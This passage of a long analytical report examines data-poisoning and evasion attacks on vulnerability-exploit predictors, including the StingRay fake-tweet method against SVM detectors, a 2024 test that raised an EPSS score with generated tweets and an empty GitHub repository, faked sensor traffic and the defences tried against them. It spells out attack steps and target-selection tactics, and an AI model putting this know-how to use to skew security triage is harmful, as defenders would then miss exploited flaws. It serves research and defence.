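|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "webshell" in tweets | 6 of 60 | 6 of 960 | 4 | 18 of 960 | 2.4 |
| "transfer" in tweets | 3 of 60 | 24 of 960 | 1 | 36 of 960 | 0.4 |
| Remote code execution in database | 30 of 60 | 240 of 960 | 1 | 240 of 960 | 1 |

V, the flaw in a file-transfer server, has all three features. Its score is −4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the predictor flags it. The attacker picks 12 unexploited vulnerabilities whose tweets contain neither word and posts one tweet about each that contains both words. After retraining, V itself is unchanged, but its score is −4 + 2.4 + 0.4 + 1 = −0.2, so the predictor no longer flags it.

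The attack can also make the predictor miss other exploited vulnerabilities. For example, a vulnerability with "webshell" in its tweets and remote code execution in its database entry, but no "transfer", sees its score drop from 1 to −0.6. The attacker can hardly avoid this with three features. With dozens, he can slightly lower the weights of many words that rarely occur together except in tweets about V, so few other vulnerabilities lose enough points to be missed.

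The database feature limits what the attacker can achieve. Suppose it were worth 3 points instead of 1. V would then start at 4, and 12 poisoned vulnerabilities would only bring it down to 1.8. The attack would need 34 to succeed, and by then "transfer" would have a negative weight, so it would count as evidence that a vulnerability is harmless. Features that the attacker can't change therefore make the attack harder, but not always impossible. The real detectors used SVMs, which set all their weights together, so they can also give more weight to the database features when the words become less informative.

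### How StingRay chooses its fake tweets

StingRay automatically selects vulnerabilities to poison. The attacker trains his own copy of the predictor and tests the attack on it before posting anything.

1. He picks a base case, which is an unexploited vulnerability whose features are within a set distance of V's. For instance, it might affect the same product. An SVM's boundary depends only on the training cases near it or on the wrong side of it, so changing a vulnerability that resembles V should move the boundary near V more than changing a distant one. It also looks less odd when people tweet about it in similar words.
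2. He copies a random selection of V's Twitter features to the base case. Copying only a few makes the case less conspicuous, but he then needs more cases. Different cases get different features, so that together they cover V's vocabulary.
3. He checks the "negative impact" of the new case by comparing the copy trained with it and without it. If one case does too much damage by itself, he discards it, because a defence might notice it.
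4. He retrains the copy on all the cases he has kept and checks whether it still flags V. If it does, he goes back to step 1, until he runs out of budget, which is a maximum number of poisoned cases. There is also a minimum, so that the attack survives if the owner filters out a few of them.
5. He measures the damage to the predictor as a whole. If the damage is too large, or the copy still flags V, he gives up.

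For the last step the researchers defined the Performance Drop Ratio:

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\text{performance of the poisoned predictor}}{\text{performance of the clean predictor}}$$

A PDR of 1 means the attack did no overall damage, and 0.9 means the predictor lost a tenth of its performance. For predictors with one rare class, such as the exploit predictor, the 2018 study measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The researchers point out that an attacker has to keep the drop smaller when the clean predictor makes few errors, because its owner is quicker to suspect a problem.

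### The 2018 result

The rebuilt exploit predictor was a linear SVM with 72 features drawn from the CVSS score, vulnerability databases, the volume of tweets and the words in them. Of the 4,140 vulnerabilities in the data, 268 (6.5%) counted as positive because they had a published proof of concept. The study describes an attacker who wants to hide an exploit he is about to use, but the simulation mostly tested whether he could hide a vulnerability from a predictor of public exploit code. Even without poisoning, the predictor's F1 score was only 40%.

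Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,932 attacks, each with a different choice of target and poisoned cases, and allowed each attack to poison at most 20 vulnerabilities. They assumed the attacker had accounts with established followers, perhaps bought or hijacked. The fake tweets were strings of keywords, because the predictor counted tweets that contained certain words and did not analyze grammar.

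| System | What the attacker could change | Maximum cases poisoned | Average cases poisoned | Successful attacks | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (neural network) | Any pixel, by a limited amount | 64 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Android malware detector (linear SVM) | Any feature | 425 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Data-breach predictor (random forest) | Records on blacklists | 50 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |
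| Exploit predictor (linear SVM) | Twitter features | 20 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |

A 6% success rate against the exploit predictor is about 116 successful attacks. They did not measurably change its overall performance, which is unsurprising because seven vulnerabilities are less than 0.3% of the roughly 2,500 in the training data.

The researchers give two reasons for the low success rate. The attacker couldn't change any feature that came from outside Twitter. And if the data contained few vulnerabilities that resembled the target, he had to poison more of them, and often reached the limit of 20 before he had poisoned enough.

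The comparison with the malware detector is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Both systems used a linear SVM but differed in almost everything else. The malware detector had 545,333 features and an F1 score of 94%. Its attacker could poison 425 apps, compared with 20 vulnerabilities for the exploit predictor, but the apps were a smaller share of the training data (0.5%, against 0.8%). Any of these differences could have affected the success rate.

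### The same predictor with more and less leverage

The data-breach predictor is a better test of leverage. It estimates whether an organisation will suffer a breach, using features such as misconfigured servers and the organisation's record on blacklists of internet addresses associated with spam or attacks. The attacker plans to hack an organisation and wants to keep the predictor from forecasting the breach. He makes organisations that haven't had a breach look as bad as his target, so that a bad record stops being a warning sign.

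The researchers simulated two versions of this attacker. One had compromised a blacklist and could change its records for many organisations. The other had broken into a few organisations and could damage their reputation on all the blacklists. The attacker who could change fewer of the features that record blacklisting over time succeeded in 5% of attempts, and the other in 63%. (The paper doesn't spell out which is which, but presumably the attacker with a single blacklist had less leverage.)

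This comparison is much better evidence than the one between malware and exploits, because the data, the learning method and the limit of 50 poisoned organisations were the same for both attackers. The attackers also differed in how many organisations they could reach, but that should have helped the one with the single blacklist, so it is unlikely to explain why he did so much worse.

The result was similar for the malware detector. When the attacker could only change features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions, he controlled about 40% of the features, and his success rate fell from 50% to 32%. In their conference slides, Suciu and colleagues say that ignoring this limit overestimates the practical success rate by 36%. When the attacker also had only a tenth of the training data, his success rate was 16%.

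Limited leverage didn't protect the image classifier, though. Attackers who could change only part of each image succeeded in 70% to 78% of attempts, compared with 70% for those who could change all of it. The researchers suggest that smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous and so more effective. Another likely reason is that a neural network computes its own features from combinations of pixels, so the pixels an attacker can still change may influence most of those features. By contrast, a tweet about a vulnerability doesn't affect its CVSS score.

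Features from sources the attacker can't reach therefore seem to protect a predictor, and Suciu and colleagues suggest drawing features from uncorrelated sources as a defence. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding what to patch first, similarly recommends weighting evidence by where it comes from and whether independent sources agree, rather than by how much of it there is. It acknowledges that someone could plant plausible discussions or proofs of concept to move a vulnerability up or down its ranking.

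### Three defences and what they cost

Suciu and colleagues also tested whether the owner of a poisoned predictor could clean the training data. They applied three defences, two of which other researchers had developed for spam filters and intrusion detectors.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) trains the predictor with and without each training case, and discards the case if it makes the predictor noticeably worse. The original version needs a set of trustworthy cases to test on, which the owner of an exploit predictor may not have, so the researchers wrote a version that doesn't need one. It first removes the most harmful cases, then lowers its threshold step by step.

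RONI didn't detect any of StingRay's poisoned vulnerabilities, as expected, since step 3 of the attack removes the ones it would catch. The damage comes from the combined effect of the remaining cases, but RONI tests each one separately. It is also slow because it needs a new round of training for each case, and some of the tests ran out of time.

Target-aware RONI (tRONI), which the researchers designed, is used after the owner has found out that the predictor missed V. It trains many small predictors that classify V correctly, each on a random subset of the data. Then it adds a suspicious training case to each subset and retrains. If the share of small predictors that now get V wrong is above a threshold, it discards the case.

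This corrected 40% of the wrong predictions, but it reduced the predictor's performance to 0.67 of normal. An F1 score of 40%, for example, would have dropped to about 27%. StingRay itself had done no measurable damage to overall performance, so the remedy would reduce it far more than the attack did. The corrections were also few, at most about 46 of the 116 or so successful attacks. And the owner has to know which vulnerability the predictor missed, which probably means someone has already been attacked.

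tRONI might still be useful for an investigation. The owner could treat the cases it rejects as suspects and look at their tweets by hand, and keep them in the training data if they turn out to be genuine. Nobody has tested this.

The third defence, Micromodels, divides the training data into time periods, trains a small model on each, and has all the models vote on which training cases look suspicious. A short attack should affect only a few of the models, so the others would outvote them. For the exploit predictor, Micromodels identified the poisoned vulnerabilities but also rejected many of the truly positive ones. Performance dropped to 0.33 of normal, and the defence didn't correct any of the wrong predictions.

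This is probably because exploits are rare. The training data contained only about 160 positive vulnerabilities, so each small model would have trained on few of them and might have treated most of the remaining positives as errors. A predictor that has lost most of its positive examples would probably miss V even without the poisoned tweets. Micromodels worked better on the data-breach predictor, whose features describe changes over time. They corrected 55% of the wrong predictions and left performance at 91% of normal.

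In principle, the owner could make these filters stricter, but the attacker can respond by choosing cases that each do less damage. When the researchers lowered the thresholds of RONI and tRONI on the malware detector, the defences found more of the poisoned apps but also rejected more genuine ones.

*Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs* proposes a different protection, a certificate that lists the signals behind each score so that people can check and contest it. This should help when someone has planted signals about the vulnerability being scored. It would help less against StingRay, whose fake tweets are about other vulnerabilities. The target vulnerability's certificate would show genuine tweets that carry little weight, without showing why.

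### The 2021 repeat

Suciu repeated the attack on the larger detector from the dissertation, and changed much of the set-up along with it.

| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the data | 4,140 | 52,551 |
| Positive cases | 268, with a public proof of concept | 1,873, with evidence of real attacks |
| Word features | Number of tweets with a given word | Whether any tweet has the word, for 1,000 to 1,300 words |
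| Training and test data | Random split | Older vulnerabilities for training, newer ones for testing |
| Vulnerabilities poisoned per attack | 7 on average, at most 20 | 100 or 500 |
| Attacks simulated | 1,932 | 289 in each of eight scenarios |
| Successful attacks | 6% | 7% to 56% |
| Average PDR | 1.00 | 0.99 to 0.87 |

The targets in 2021 were vulnerabilities that people had exploited in real attacks and that the clean detector had correctly flagged. The eight scenarios varied how many vulnerabilities the attacker poisoned, how closely those had to resemble the target, and how many of the target's features he copied to each.

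| Vulnerabilities poisoned | Features copied to each | Success with a strict similarity limit | Success with a looser limit | Average PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8% | 7% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 0.97 |
| 500 | 10 | 24% | 23% | 0.95 |
| 500 | 50 | 53% | 56% | 0.87 |

The attack's success depended most on the number of poisoned vulnerabilities. With 100, the number of features the attacker copied hardly mattered, and the attack never succeeded in more than 10% of cases. With 500, copying 50 features instead of 10 more than doubled the success rate.

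One reason may be that the detector ignored words that appeared in tweets about fewer than 100 vulnerabilities in the training data. Suppose a word appears in tweets about exactly 100 vulnerabilities, 40 of them exploited. If the attacker adds the word to tweets about 100 unexploited vulnerabilities, the exploited share drops from 40% to 20%, still far above the 3.6% average. If he adds it to tweets about 500, the share drops to under 7%, and the word is almost useless.

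The similarity limit made almost no difference. This casts some doubt on one explanation for the 2018 result, that attacks failed because there were too few similar vulnerabilities to poison. But the 2021 data set was more than twelve times as large, so there may have been enough similar vulnerabilities under either limit.

The results for 100 poisoned vulnerabilities are close to the 6% result from 2018, and the budgets are roughly comparable. The 20 vulnerabilities allowed in 2018 were 0.8% of the training data. In 2021 the training data started at about 30% of all the vulnerabilities and grew over time, so 100 vulnerabilities were at most about 0.6% of it and 500 were at most about 3%. A larger budget could therefore explain part of the increase.

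The 2021 detector was probably also easier to poison. The words in tweets were much better predictors than the database features, which had kept many predictions from changing in 2018, so an attacker who could write tweets controlled most of what made the detector useful. One tweet was also enough to turn on a word feature for a vulnerability, whereas in 2018 the attacker had to match the number of tweets.

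Suciu also set the negative-impact check in step 3 so loosely that it hardly restricted the attacker, because individual poisoned vulnerabilities seemed inconspicuous anyway. The attacker could accept a drop of up to 20% in overall performance. The 2018 attacks had a stricter limit on the impact of each case. Since all of this changed at the same time, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

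The most successful attacks were not very stealthy. With 500 vulnerabilities and 50 features, the detector lost 13% of its performance on average, with a median loss of 10%, though the loss varied widely between targets. An owner who compares each new version with the previous one on the same vulnerabilities might notice a drop of this size, but could also blame it on changes in how people write about exploits.

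Suciu concludes that the attack is practical because it needs "relatively few resources", namely thousands of accounts that post about hundreds of vulnerabilities. Basic accounts cost $160 per thousand in 2021, so the attacker would spend several hundred dollars. The simulation assumes accounts with established statistics, which are more expensive, though basic ones might have been good enough against this detector.

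### What the simulations bound

Both experiments used a white-box attacker, who knows the features, the learning method and the training data. This assumption is more realistic for an exploit predictor than for many other systems, because little about a predictor built on public data can be kept secret. On the malware detector, secrecy about features was the best protection, and at most 12% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew 60% of the features or fewer.

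Suciu and colleagues used the white-box attacker to find an upper bound on what weaker attackers could do. However, the 6% is a bound only for this attack, with at most 20 poisoned vulnerabilities, against this predictor. With a larger poisoning budget, the same method did nine times as well against a different predictor in 2021. A better method, or an attacker who could also change database entries, might do better still.

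In some ways the simulated attacker has an easier task than a real one, because he copies V's features from the tweets people posted about V. A real attacker would have to plant his tweets before most people had heard of V, so he would have to guess which words they would use. He could base the guess on tweets about similar vulnerabilities, but if people chose different words, he would have diluted the wrong ones.

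The attacker would also have to wait for the next round of training. The 2021 detector needed retraining every six months, and its training data left out vulnerabilities disclosed in the previous year because evidence of attacks can take that long to appear. It seems to ignore tweets posted more than 365 days after disclosure. To influence the next version, he would have to tweet about vulnerabilities that were nearly a year old, then hold back his exploit until they had entered the training data. Meanwhile, people would be patching V. The simulation added the fake tweets directly to the data, so it didn't measure how much the delay would hurt his attack.

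On the other hand, a low success rate matters less to the attacker than it seems, because he first tests the attack on his own copy of the predictor. If he knows the predictor well, he learns that an attack will fail before he buys any accounts. A success rate of 6% then means about one in 17 vulnerabilities can be hidden within the budget, and someone with several exploits could choose the one that is easiest to hide.

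Research on image classifiers suggests that targets do differ in this way. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that poisoning was easy when the attacker controlled 1% of the training data. When the attacker controlled less, some targets were much harder to attack than others. A measure taken from the model's training could predict which ones, but it wasn't reliable on a more difficult set of images. No published study has tried to predict which vulnerabilities are easiest to hide from an exploit predictor.

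The success rates also leave out the exploits that the predictor would miss without any poisoning. Suciu describes a setting at which the clean 2021 detector finds half of the exploited vulnerabilities, with a precision of 32%, so an attacker who does nothing would already have a 50% chance of escaping it. If the success rates in the table also hold at this setting, poisoning 500 vulnerabilities would raise that chance to about 78%. Poisoning 100 would raise it to at most 55%, which would hardly be worth the effort.

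## The 2024 test on EPSS: generated tweets and an empty repository

The Maryland group attacked predictors it had built or rebuilt for its own experiments. In December 2024 Ido Ikar, a data scientist at the security vendor Morphisec, tried to move a score in EPSS itself. He had ChatGPT write tweets about one old vulnerability and opened a GitHub repository that was presented as an exploit for it but held only an empty Python file. He reported in *Exploiting Trusted Systems* (2024) that the vulnerability's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14. Of the four published experiments, only this one planted signals in public, where a working service could pick them up. It also provides the weakest evidence, and the rise was almost certainly a hundred times smaller than those figures suggest.

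### EPSS in December 2024

EPSS was then in its third version, in use since March 2023. The model consisted of 65 decision trees, each up to 20 questions deep. The trees were trained one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The same fake signal can add more to one CVE's score than to another's, because its effect depends on the answers to the other questions on the CVE's path through each tree.

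The 1,477 features fall into ten families:

| Family | Features | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 | NVD |
| Type of weakness | 188 | NVD |
| Key phrases in the description | 147 | CVE record |
| Number and type of references | 17 | CVE record and NVD |
| Severity components (CVSS) | 15 | NVD |
| Checks in scanning and attack tools | 4 | Nuclei, Jaeles, Intrigue, Sn1per |
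| Published exploit code | 3 | Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit |
| Presence on a public list | 3 | US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, Google Project Zero, Trend Micro |
| Mentions on Twitter | 3 | Counts over 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

Jacobs and colleagues measured each feature's influence with SHAP values, which split a score into contributions from individual features. Exploit code was the most influential family, but the most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE record, followed by the description phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution" and by exploit code in Exploit-DB. Ikar changed none of these. His manipulation relied on four other features out of 1,477, a yes/no flag for code on GitHub and three Twitter counts.

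The GitHub flag was rare enough to be informative, though. At the end of 2022, it was set for 4,049 of 192,035 CVEs, about 2%. GitHub was also becoming a more important source, since people published exploit code there for 1,591 CVEs that year, compared with 196 in Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit.

Many people see EPSS scores without looking for them. Empirical Security says more than 100 vendors use EPSS, in products including Microsoft's Defender, Amazon's Inspector and GitHub's Dependabot, which alerts developers when their projects depend on vulnerable software. In October 2024, GitHub also began showing EPSS probabilities and percentiles in its Advisory Database, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities (GitHub, 2024). So an empty GitHub repository could, in principle, change a score that GitHub shows to developers.

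### The test

Ikar chose CVE-2017-1235 because it had no exploit code on GitHub and hardly any mentions on Twitter, so both signals had room to rise. He understood the GitHub feature as a flag that records whether any exploit code exists, whatever its quality, and he used the empty file to test that. After he planted the tweets and the repository, the reported probability rose from 0.1 to 0.14 and the percentile from the 41st to the 51st.

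He doesn't say how many tweets he posted, from how many accounts, or over how many days. This makes the test hard to repeat and its cost hard to estimate, though it can't have been high. Morphisec sells a product for prioritising vulnerabilities, and the article ends with an advertisement for it.

Ikar acknowledges that something else could have changed the score, but he points out that it had changed only once before, more than a year earlier, and then changed again right after he acted.

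### 0.1 or 0.1%

A probability of 0.1 can't be at the 41st percentile. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, put a score of 0.10 at about the 88th percentile of the more than 170,000 CVEs scored in March 2022. Those scores predate the third version of EPSS, in which 0.10 was above the 92nd percentile, since only 7.3% of CVEs scored 0.088 or more on 1 December 2022.

Ikar's figures make sense as percentages, and the official advice is to show EPSS scores that way, for example as "15.3% (92nd)". If so, the score rose from 0.10% to 0.14%, meaning the predicted chance that sensors would see an attack in the next 30 days went from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 700.

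This also explains how such a small change could move the CVE up ten percentiles. Most CVEs score close to zero, so a few hundredths of a percentage point separate tens of thousands of them. About 239,000 CVEs had a CVSS score in March 2025, so ten percentiles represent roughly 24,000 vulnerabilities, which CVE-2017-1235 overtook by gaining 0.04 percentage points.

The new score was far below any cut-off that a security team is likely to use. It would have to be about 70 times higher to reach the 10% cut-off, and about 260 times higher to reach 36%, where Jacobs and colleagues found the best balance of precision and recall. The score was at the 51st percentile, so a team that works through the top 15% of scores wouldn't have reached it either.

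The percentile matters more to teams that use it directly. CERT/CC describes a way to raise or lower a patch's urgency according to the vulnerability's EPSS percentile. CVE-2017-1235 would have crossed a threshold set at the median, but that would be a strange threshold, because half of all CVEs are above the median and attackers exploit only around 6%.

### What the same push could do elsewhere on the scale

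Ikar picked a vulnerability whose probability was very hard to move. Gradient-boosted classifiers normally add up their trees on a scale of log-odds and then convert the sum $s$ into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The same addition to $s$ therefore changes the probability much more in the middle of the scale than near zero. Going from 0.10% to 0.14% multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by about 1.4. If the planted signals multiplied the odds of other vulnerabilities by 1.4 too, their scores would change like this:

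| Score before | Score after | Cut-off crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.14% | None |
| 1% | 1.4% | None |
| 7.5% | 10.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 36% |
| 50% | 58.3% | Already above both |

An attacker who wants to create a decoy would start with a vulnerability just below the cut-off. The calculation is only an illustration, because the model's trees don't raise every CVE's score by the same amount. A GitHub repository might add more to the score of a remotely exploitable flaw in popular software than to that of an obscure one, or almost nothing if Exploit-DB already has code for the flaw.

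The attacker also needs a vulnerability whose GitHub flag is still off, and there are probably plenty. Just under 14,000 CVEs scored 0.088 or more in December 2022, but the flag was on for only 4,049 CVEs in total, so at least about 9,900 of the high-scoring CVEs had no recorded code on GitHub. Most vulnerabilities just below the cut-off probably had none either.

Log4Shell shows how far a single signal can move a high EPSS score. It was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, and attackers exploited it heavily from December 2021. *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) describes FIRST's review of how the second version of EPSS scored it. The score fell by more than 30 percentage points when a Metasploit module for Log4Shell disappeared from public view, and recovered when the module returned about 25 days later. Attacks continued throughout,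 and people were publishing many new variants of the exploit on GitHub.

Nobody is known to have removed the module to lower the score, and an outsider couldn't have done so, because Metasploit's maintainers control its contents. The episode also involved a different model and a more selective source than GitHub. But it is better evidence than Ikar's test that one yes/no feature can decide whether a vulnerability clears a cut-off, because the score fell and rose again with the same signal.

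An attacker may not need to manipulate anything to hide a vulnerability from a team that uses the 36% cut-off. Parla looked at 250 vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue between March 2023 and July 2024. More than two thirds scored below 36% just before they were added. Those scores weren't necessarily wrong, because EPSS predicts what its suppliers' sensors will detect, while CISA's catalogue reflects attacks on a different set of organisations (CERT/CC, 2022). Either way, a vulnerability may well stay below the cut-off while an attacker is using it.

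### Whether the planted signals caused the rise

Ikar tested one vulnerability and had no control group. His argument from the stable history is reasonable. If a score changes by itself about once in 21 months, roughly how long the third version had been running, the chance of a change in any particular month is about 5%. But a 5% chance isn't negligible for a single trial, and the estimate assumes that changes hit vulnerabilities at random.

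They sometimes don't. The score histories in cvelogic's *CVE-2025-4635*, cvelogic's *CVE-2025-4591* and cvelogic's *CVE-2025-4513* show that all three vulnerabilities rose on 18 November 2025 and fell again on 21 November:

| Vulnerability | Before | From 18 November | From 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-4635 | 0.20% | 0.35% | 0.23% |
| CVE-2025-4591 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| CVE-2025-4513 | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.07% |

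Each of these rises was proportionally larger than Ikar's. The cause is unknown, but the shared dates suggest a change in EPSS or its data feeds rather than three separate discoveries about the vulnerabilities. The rises occurred under the fourth version of EPSS, so they don't show that the third version did the same in December 2024. The rises illustrate why a test of this kind needs a comparison group. Even without a fault in the feeds, a score can change when a CVE's age passes a threshold in one of the trees.

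Ikar changed two signals at once on a single vulnerability, so even if he caused the rise, his result can't separate the effect of the tweets from that of the repository. A better test would have split, say, 40 old vulnerabilities with similar scores at random into four groups that got tweets, a repository, both or neither.

It is unclear whether EPSS still received tweets after X began charging for access. EPSS co-developer Jay Jacobs still had current data in Cyentia's *The Death of Infosec Twitter*, from July 2023. He counted an average of 1,272 tweets about CVEs per weekday before Elon Musk bought the platform and 333 in the three weeks to 12 July 2023. He was probably counting the same feed that EPSS used, since 1,272 is close to the median of 1,308 a day that Jacobs and colleagues reported for the EPSS data. Excluding automated posts, the number fell from about 500 to 66 a day, according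 to SC Media.

The next firm date is March 2025, when the fourth version came out. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* says the developers had removed "a handful of sources that stopped updating", without naming them. Twitter is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess. If the Twitter feed had stopped by December 2024, Ikar's tweets had no effect, and any change in the score came from the repository.

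The repository's effect is uncertain too. Cyentia, a research company, supplied EPSS with data on published exploit code, and Jacobs and colleagues don't explain how it decided what counted as exploit code. By 2026 a classifier, software that sorts repositories by their content, was making that decision. If it, or something like it, was already in use in December 2024 and judged this repository correctly, it would have ignored an empty file. In that case the tweets must have caused the rise, unless the feed of tweets had stopped. If it had, neither signal reached the model and the rise was a coincidence.

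The score's later history could help show whether the tweets or the repository raised it. Tweets drop out of the counts after 7, 30 and 90 days, whereas the GitHub flag presumably stays on while the collectors still list the repository. If Ikar stopped tweeting by 17 December 2024, his last tweets would have left the 90-day count by 17 March 2025, the day the fourth version of EPSS replaced the third. If the score fell back to 0.10% when the tweets left one of the three counts, they probably caused the rise. If it stayed at 0.14%, the repository is the more likely cause, although a permanent change unrelated to either would look the same. Ikar's article appeared on 19 December, too early to include these later scores.

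### Versions 4 and 5

The history of EPSS since its first release looks like this:

| Version | Start | Model and inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 (daily scores) | Logistic regression with 16 features, simple enough for a spreadsheet |
| 2 | Early 2022 | Boosted trees with 1,164 features |
| 3 | March 2023 | Boosted trees with 1,477 features |
| 4 | March 2025 | Adds web mentions, more kinds of attack records and two other sources; drops sources that had stopped updating |
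| 5 | June 2026 | Better classifier for published exploit code; refined calibration |

The fourth version added mentions of vulnerabilities from hundreds of websites and news feeds. This probably makes crude flooding harder than it was on Twitter, since an attacker would have to get text onto a site that EPSS follows. Flooding is still possible, because some of those sites may publish material from outsiders or repeat each other's reports. Empirical Security doesn't say how the model counts such repetition.

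The version also uses public reports from HackerOne, a platform where researchers report vulnerabilities for rewards, and records which vulnerabilities are scanned for by Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Where NVD hasn't yet analysed a vulnerability, the model uses data in the CVE record, which often comes from the vendor. That gives vendors somewhat more influence than before on the scores of their own products.

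For the fifth version, Empirical Security improved the classifier that detects and categorises published exploit code, which should help against repositories like Ikar's. The company measured the gain on real vulnerabilities, where the model's score for ranking exploited ones above the rest rose from 0.514 to 0.633. It didn't report a test on repositories planted to mislead, and neither release announcement discusses manipulation.

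They also provide little evidence about retraining. The company writes that the accuracy of the third version had "slowly and just slightly degraded" over two years, which suggests that the model stayed much the same. Ikar's test was therefore an evasion attack on a fixed model, whose training data ended two years before he posted anything. His signals could have entered the training data of the fourth version as an example of a vulnerability with a GitHub repository and no attacks, but a single example would hardly affect the model.

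To weaken the GitHub flag by poisoning, an attacker would have to create many repositories for unexploited vulnerabilities and then wait, perhaps for more than a year, without knowing which months of data the next version will be trained on.

### Fake attacks on the sensors

Fake attack traffic could do more damage than fake tweets, because EPSS's developers use records of real attacks to train the model and to evaluate it. False records could therefore corrupt both the model and the test that should reveal the damage.

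In the third version, the records came from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise, which run intrusion-detection devices and honeypots (machines set up to attract attacks). For each CVE and day, EPSS records a yes if any of the four reports exploitation, and a no otherwise. This rule catches attacks that only one supplier can see, but it also lets in a false record from a single supplier unless data cleaning removes it. Jacobs and colleagues mention cleaning but don't describe it.

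The sender wouldn't need a vulnerable target, because EPSS also counts exploit attempts against machines that don't have the flaw. Tests by researchers and companies can get into the records the same way, so some unintentional pollution probably happens already.

One of several limits on what an attacker could gain is that a sensor needs a signature for each attack. According to CERT/CC, only about 10% of CVEs had one in 2022. At that rate, about 19,000 of the 192,035 CVEs in the 2023 data would have a signature. Exploitation had already been recorded for 12,243 CVEs, which leaves perhaps 7,000 that fake traffic could newly mark as exploited. This is only a rough estimate, because the signature rate and the exploitation count come from different data.

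The daily score also doesn't use the attack records, so fake traffic targeting V wouldn't raise V's score until the next version. CISA's catalogue may offer a shortcut, because presence in it is a feature in the daily score and CISA's criteria include attempts that specifically target a vulnerability. Faked attempts could then affect the score immediately, but only if they fooled the agency's staff and not just a sensor.

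A few false records would also have little effect on the model as a whole, because the fourth version has evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. They could have more effect on small groups of vulnerabilities, such as those from a single vendor. The third version had a separate feature for each vendor with at least ten CVEs. Suppose a small vendor has ten, none of them exploited, and someone sends fake attacks for three. The vendor's share of exploited vulnerabilities goes from zero to 30%, almost five times the average, and the retrained model might score its next vulnerability higher. The score might also stay the same, because training adds a question to a tree only if it reduces the error by a minimum amount, and three vulnerabilities may not be enough.

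To suppress evidence of exploitation, an attacker can't delete records, but he can avoid the sensors. These are mostly devices at the edge of company networks, so they detect mass attacks over the internet well but attacks on medical equipment, cars or industrial systems poorly. CERT/CC observed that EPSS gave low scores to vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices that attackers were known to exploit. Even when attackers aren't trying to avoid the sensors, such vulnerabilities enter the training data as "not exploited", and the model learns to predict few attacks on similar ones.

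The suppliers have more influence than outsiders because they decide what their sensors look for and what they share. Parla found two Fortinet vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue whose EPSS scores never reached 36%, even though Fortinet supplies EPSS with attack data. One score stayed near zero for six months. She suggests that the data has a blind spot and doesn't accuse anyone of withholding records. A supplier trying to hide attacks on its own products would find it difficult, because other suppliers could still report them.

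The fourth version of EPSS adds records of malware and detections by security software on individual computers. These are probably harder for outsiders to fake than network traffic, because a sensor on the open internet accepts connections from anyone.

None of the four experiments on exploit predictors tried to pollute attack records. EPSS's developers know of no manipulation, but that is weak reassurance about the attack data. If they can't tell a researcher's test from a criminal's attack, they probably can't recognise an attack staged to mislead them either. Agreement between suppliers would be more reassuring. A real mass attack should reach several sensor networks, so a vulnerability is worth checking if only one supplier reports attacks on it, from a few source addresses.

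### What secrecy protects

In CERT/CC's article, the author complained that EPSS was open only in the sense that anyone could attend meetings and ask questions. A handful of people had access to the code and the data. Members of the FIRST working group had no more information than readers of the website, and no formal body oversaw the model. The author also worried that the service could end if a few key people left or began charging for the data.

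Some of this is out of date because the article is about the second version and the developers have since published much more about the third. Parla still objected that their paper doesn't document the precise features.

Secrecy makes attacks harder, as the 2018 experiments on a malware detector showed. Someone who wants to poison the EPSS model can't see which label each vulnerability has on a given day, and can't test the attack on an exact copy of the model first.

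Ikar only had to read which signals EPSS used, pick two that he could write to, and look up the free daily score afterwards. Customers of Empirical Security's paid data service, *EPSS Models*, get new scores every hour and can list all CVEs whose score has changed by more than 0.0001. Ikar changed the score by 0.0004, so the CVE would have been on that list.

An attacker could also build a copy of the model by collecting the public features of the more than 318,000 CVEs that EPSS scores and training decision trees to reproduce the published scores. The copy would be imperfect, because he would have to guess how EPSS builds some of its features, but he could use it to look for vulnerabilities whose scores are just below a cut-off and easy to raise above it. This is an inference from public information, and none of the four experiments attempted it.

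Withdrawing the scores would stop this but make EPSS useless, so the maintainers can only choose which other details to keep secret. Sensor locations are the clearest case. CERT/CC, despite its complaints, agreed that Fortinet and AlienVault shouldn't disclose them, since an attacker who knew them could avoid the sensors or send them fake traffic. Trained weights and the dates of the training data are also worth protecting, at least until the next version is out.

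The benefit of not saying which feeds are active is harder to see. An attacker can find out by planting a signal and checking the score, as Ikar did. Readers of his test, however, can't tell whether EPSS counted any of his tweets. Ikar advises organisations to investigate any significant change in a score. To do that, they would need to know which feeds are active and have a better idea of which changes are significant, because ordinary scores near zero can double and fall back within three days.

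## Exploit code on GitHub: decoys, removals and missing code

The empty repository Ikar planted could only have raised a score through a feature that ignores what a repository contains. Some features count the people interested in a repository, and others describe its code. Both kinds take more work to fool, and they also react differently when genuine code disappears.

### From repository to model input

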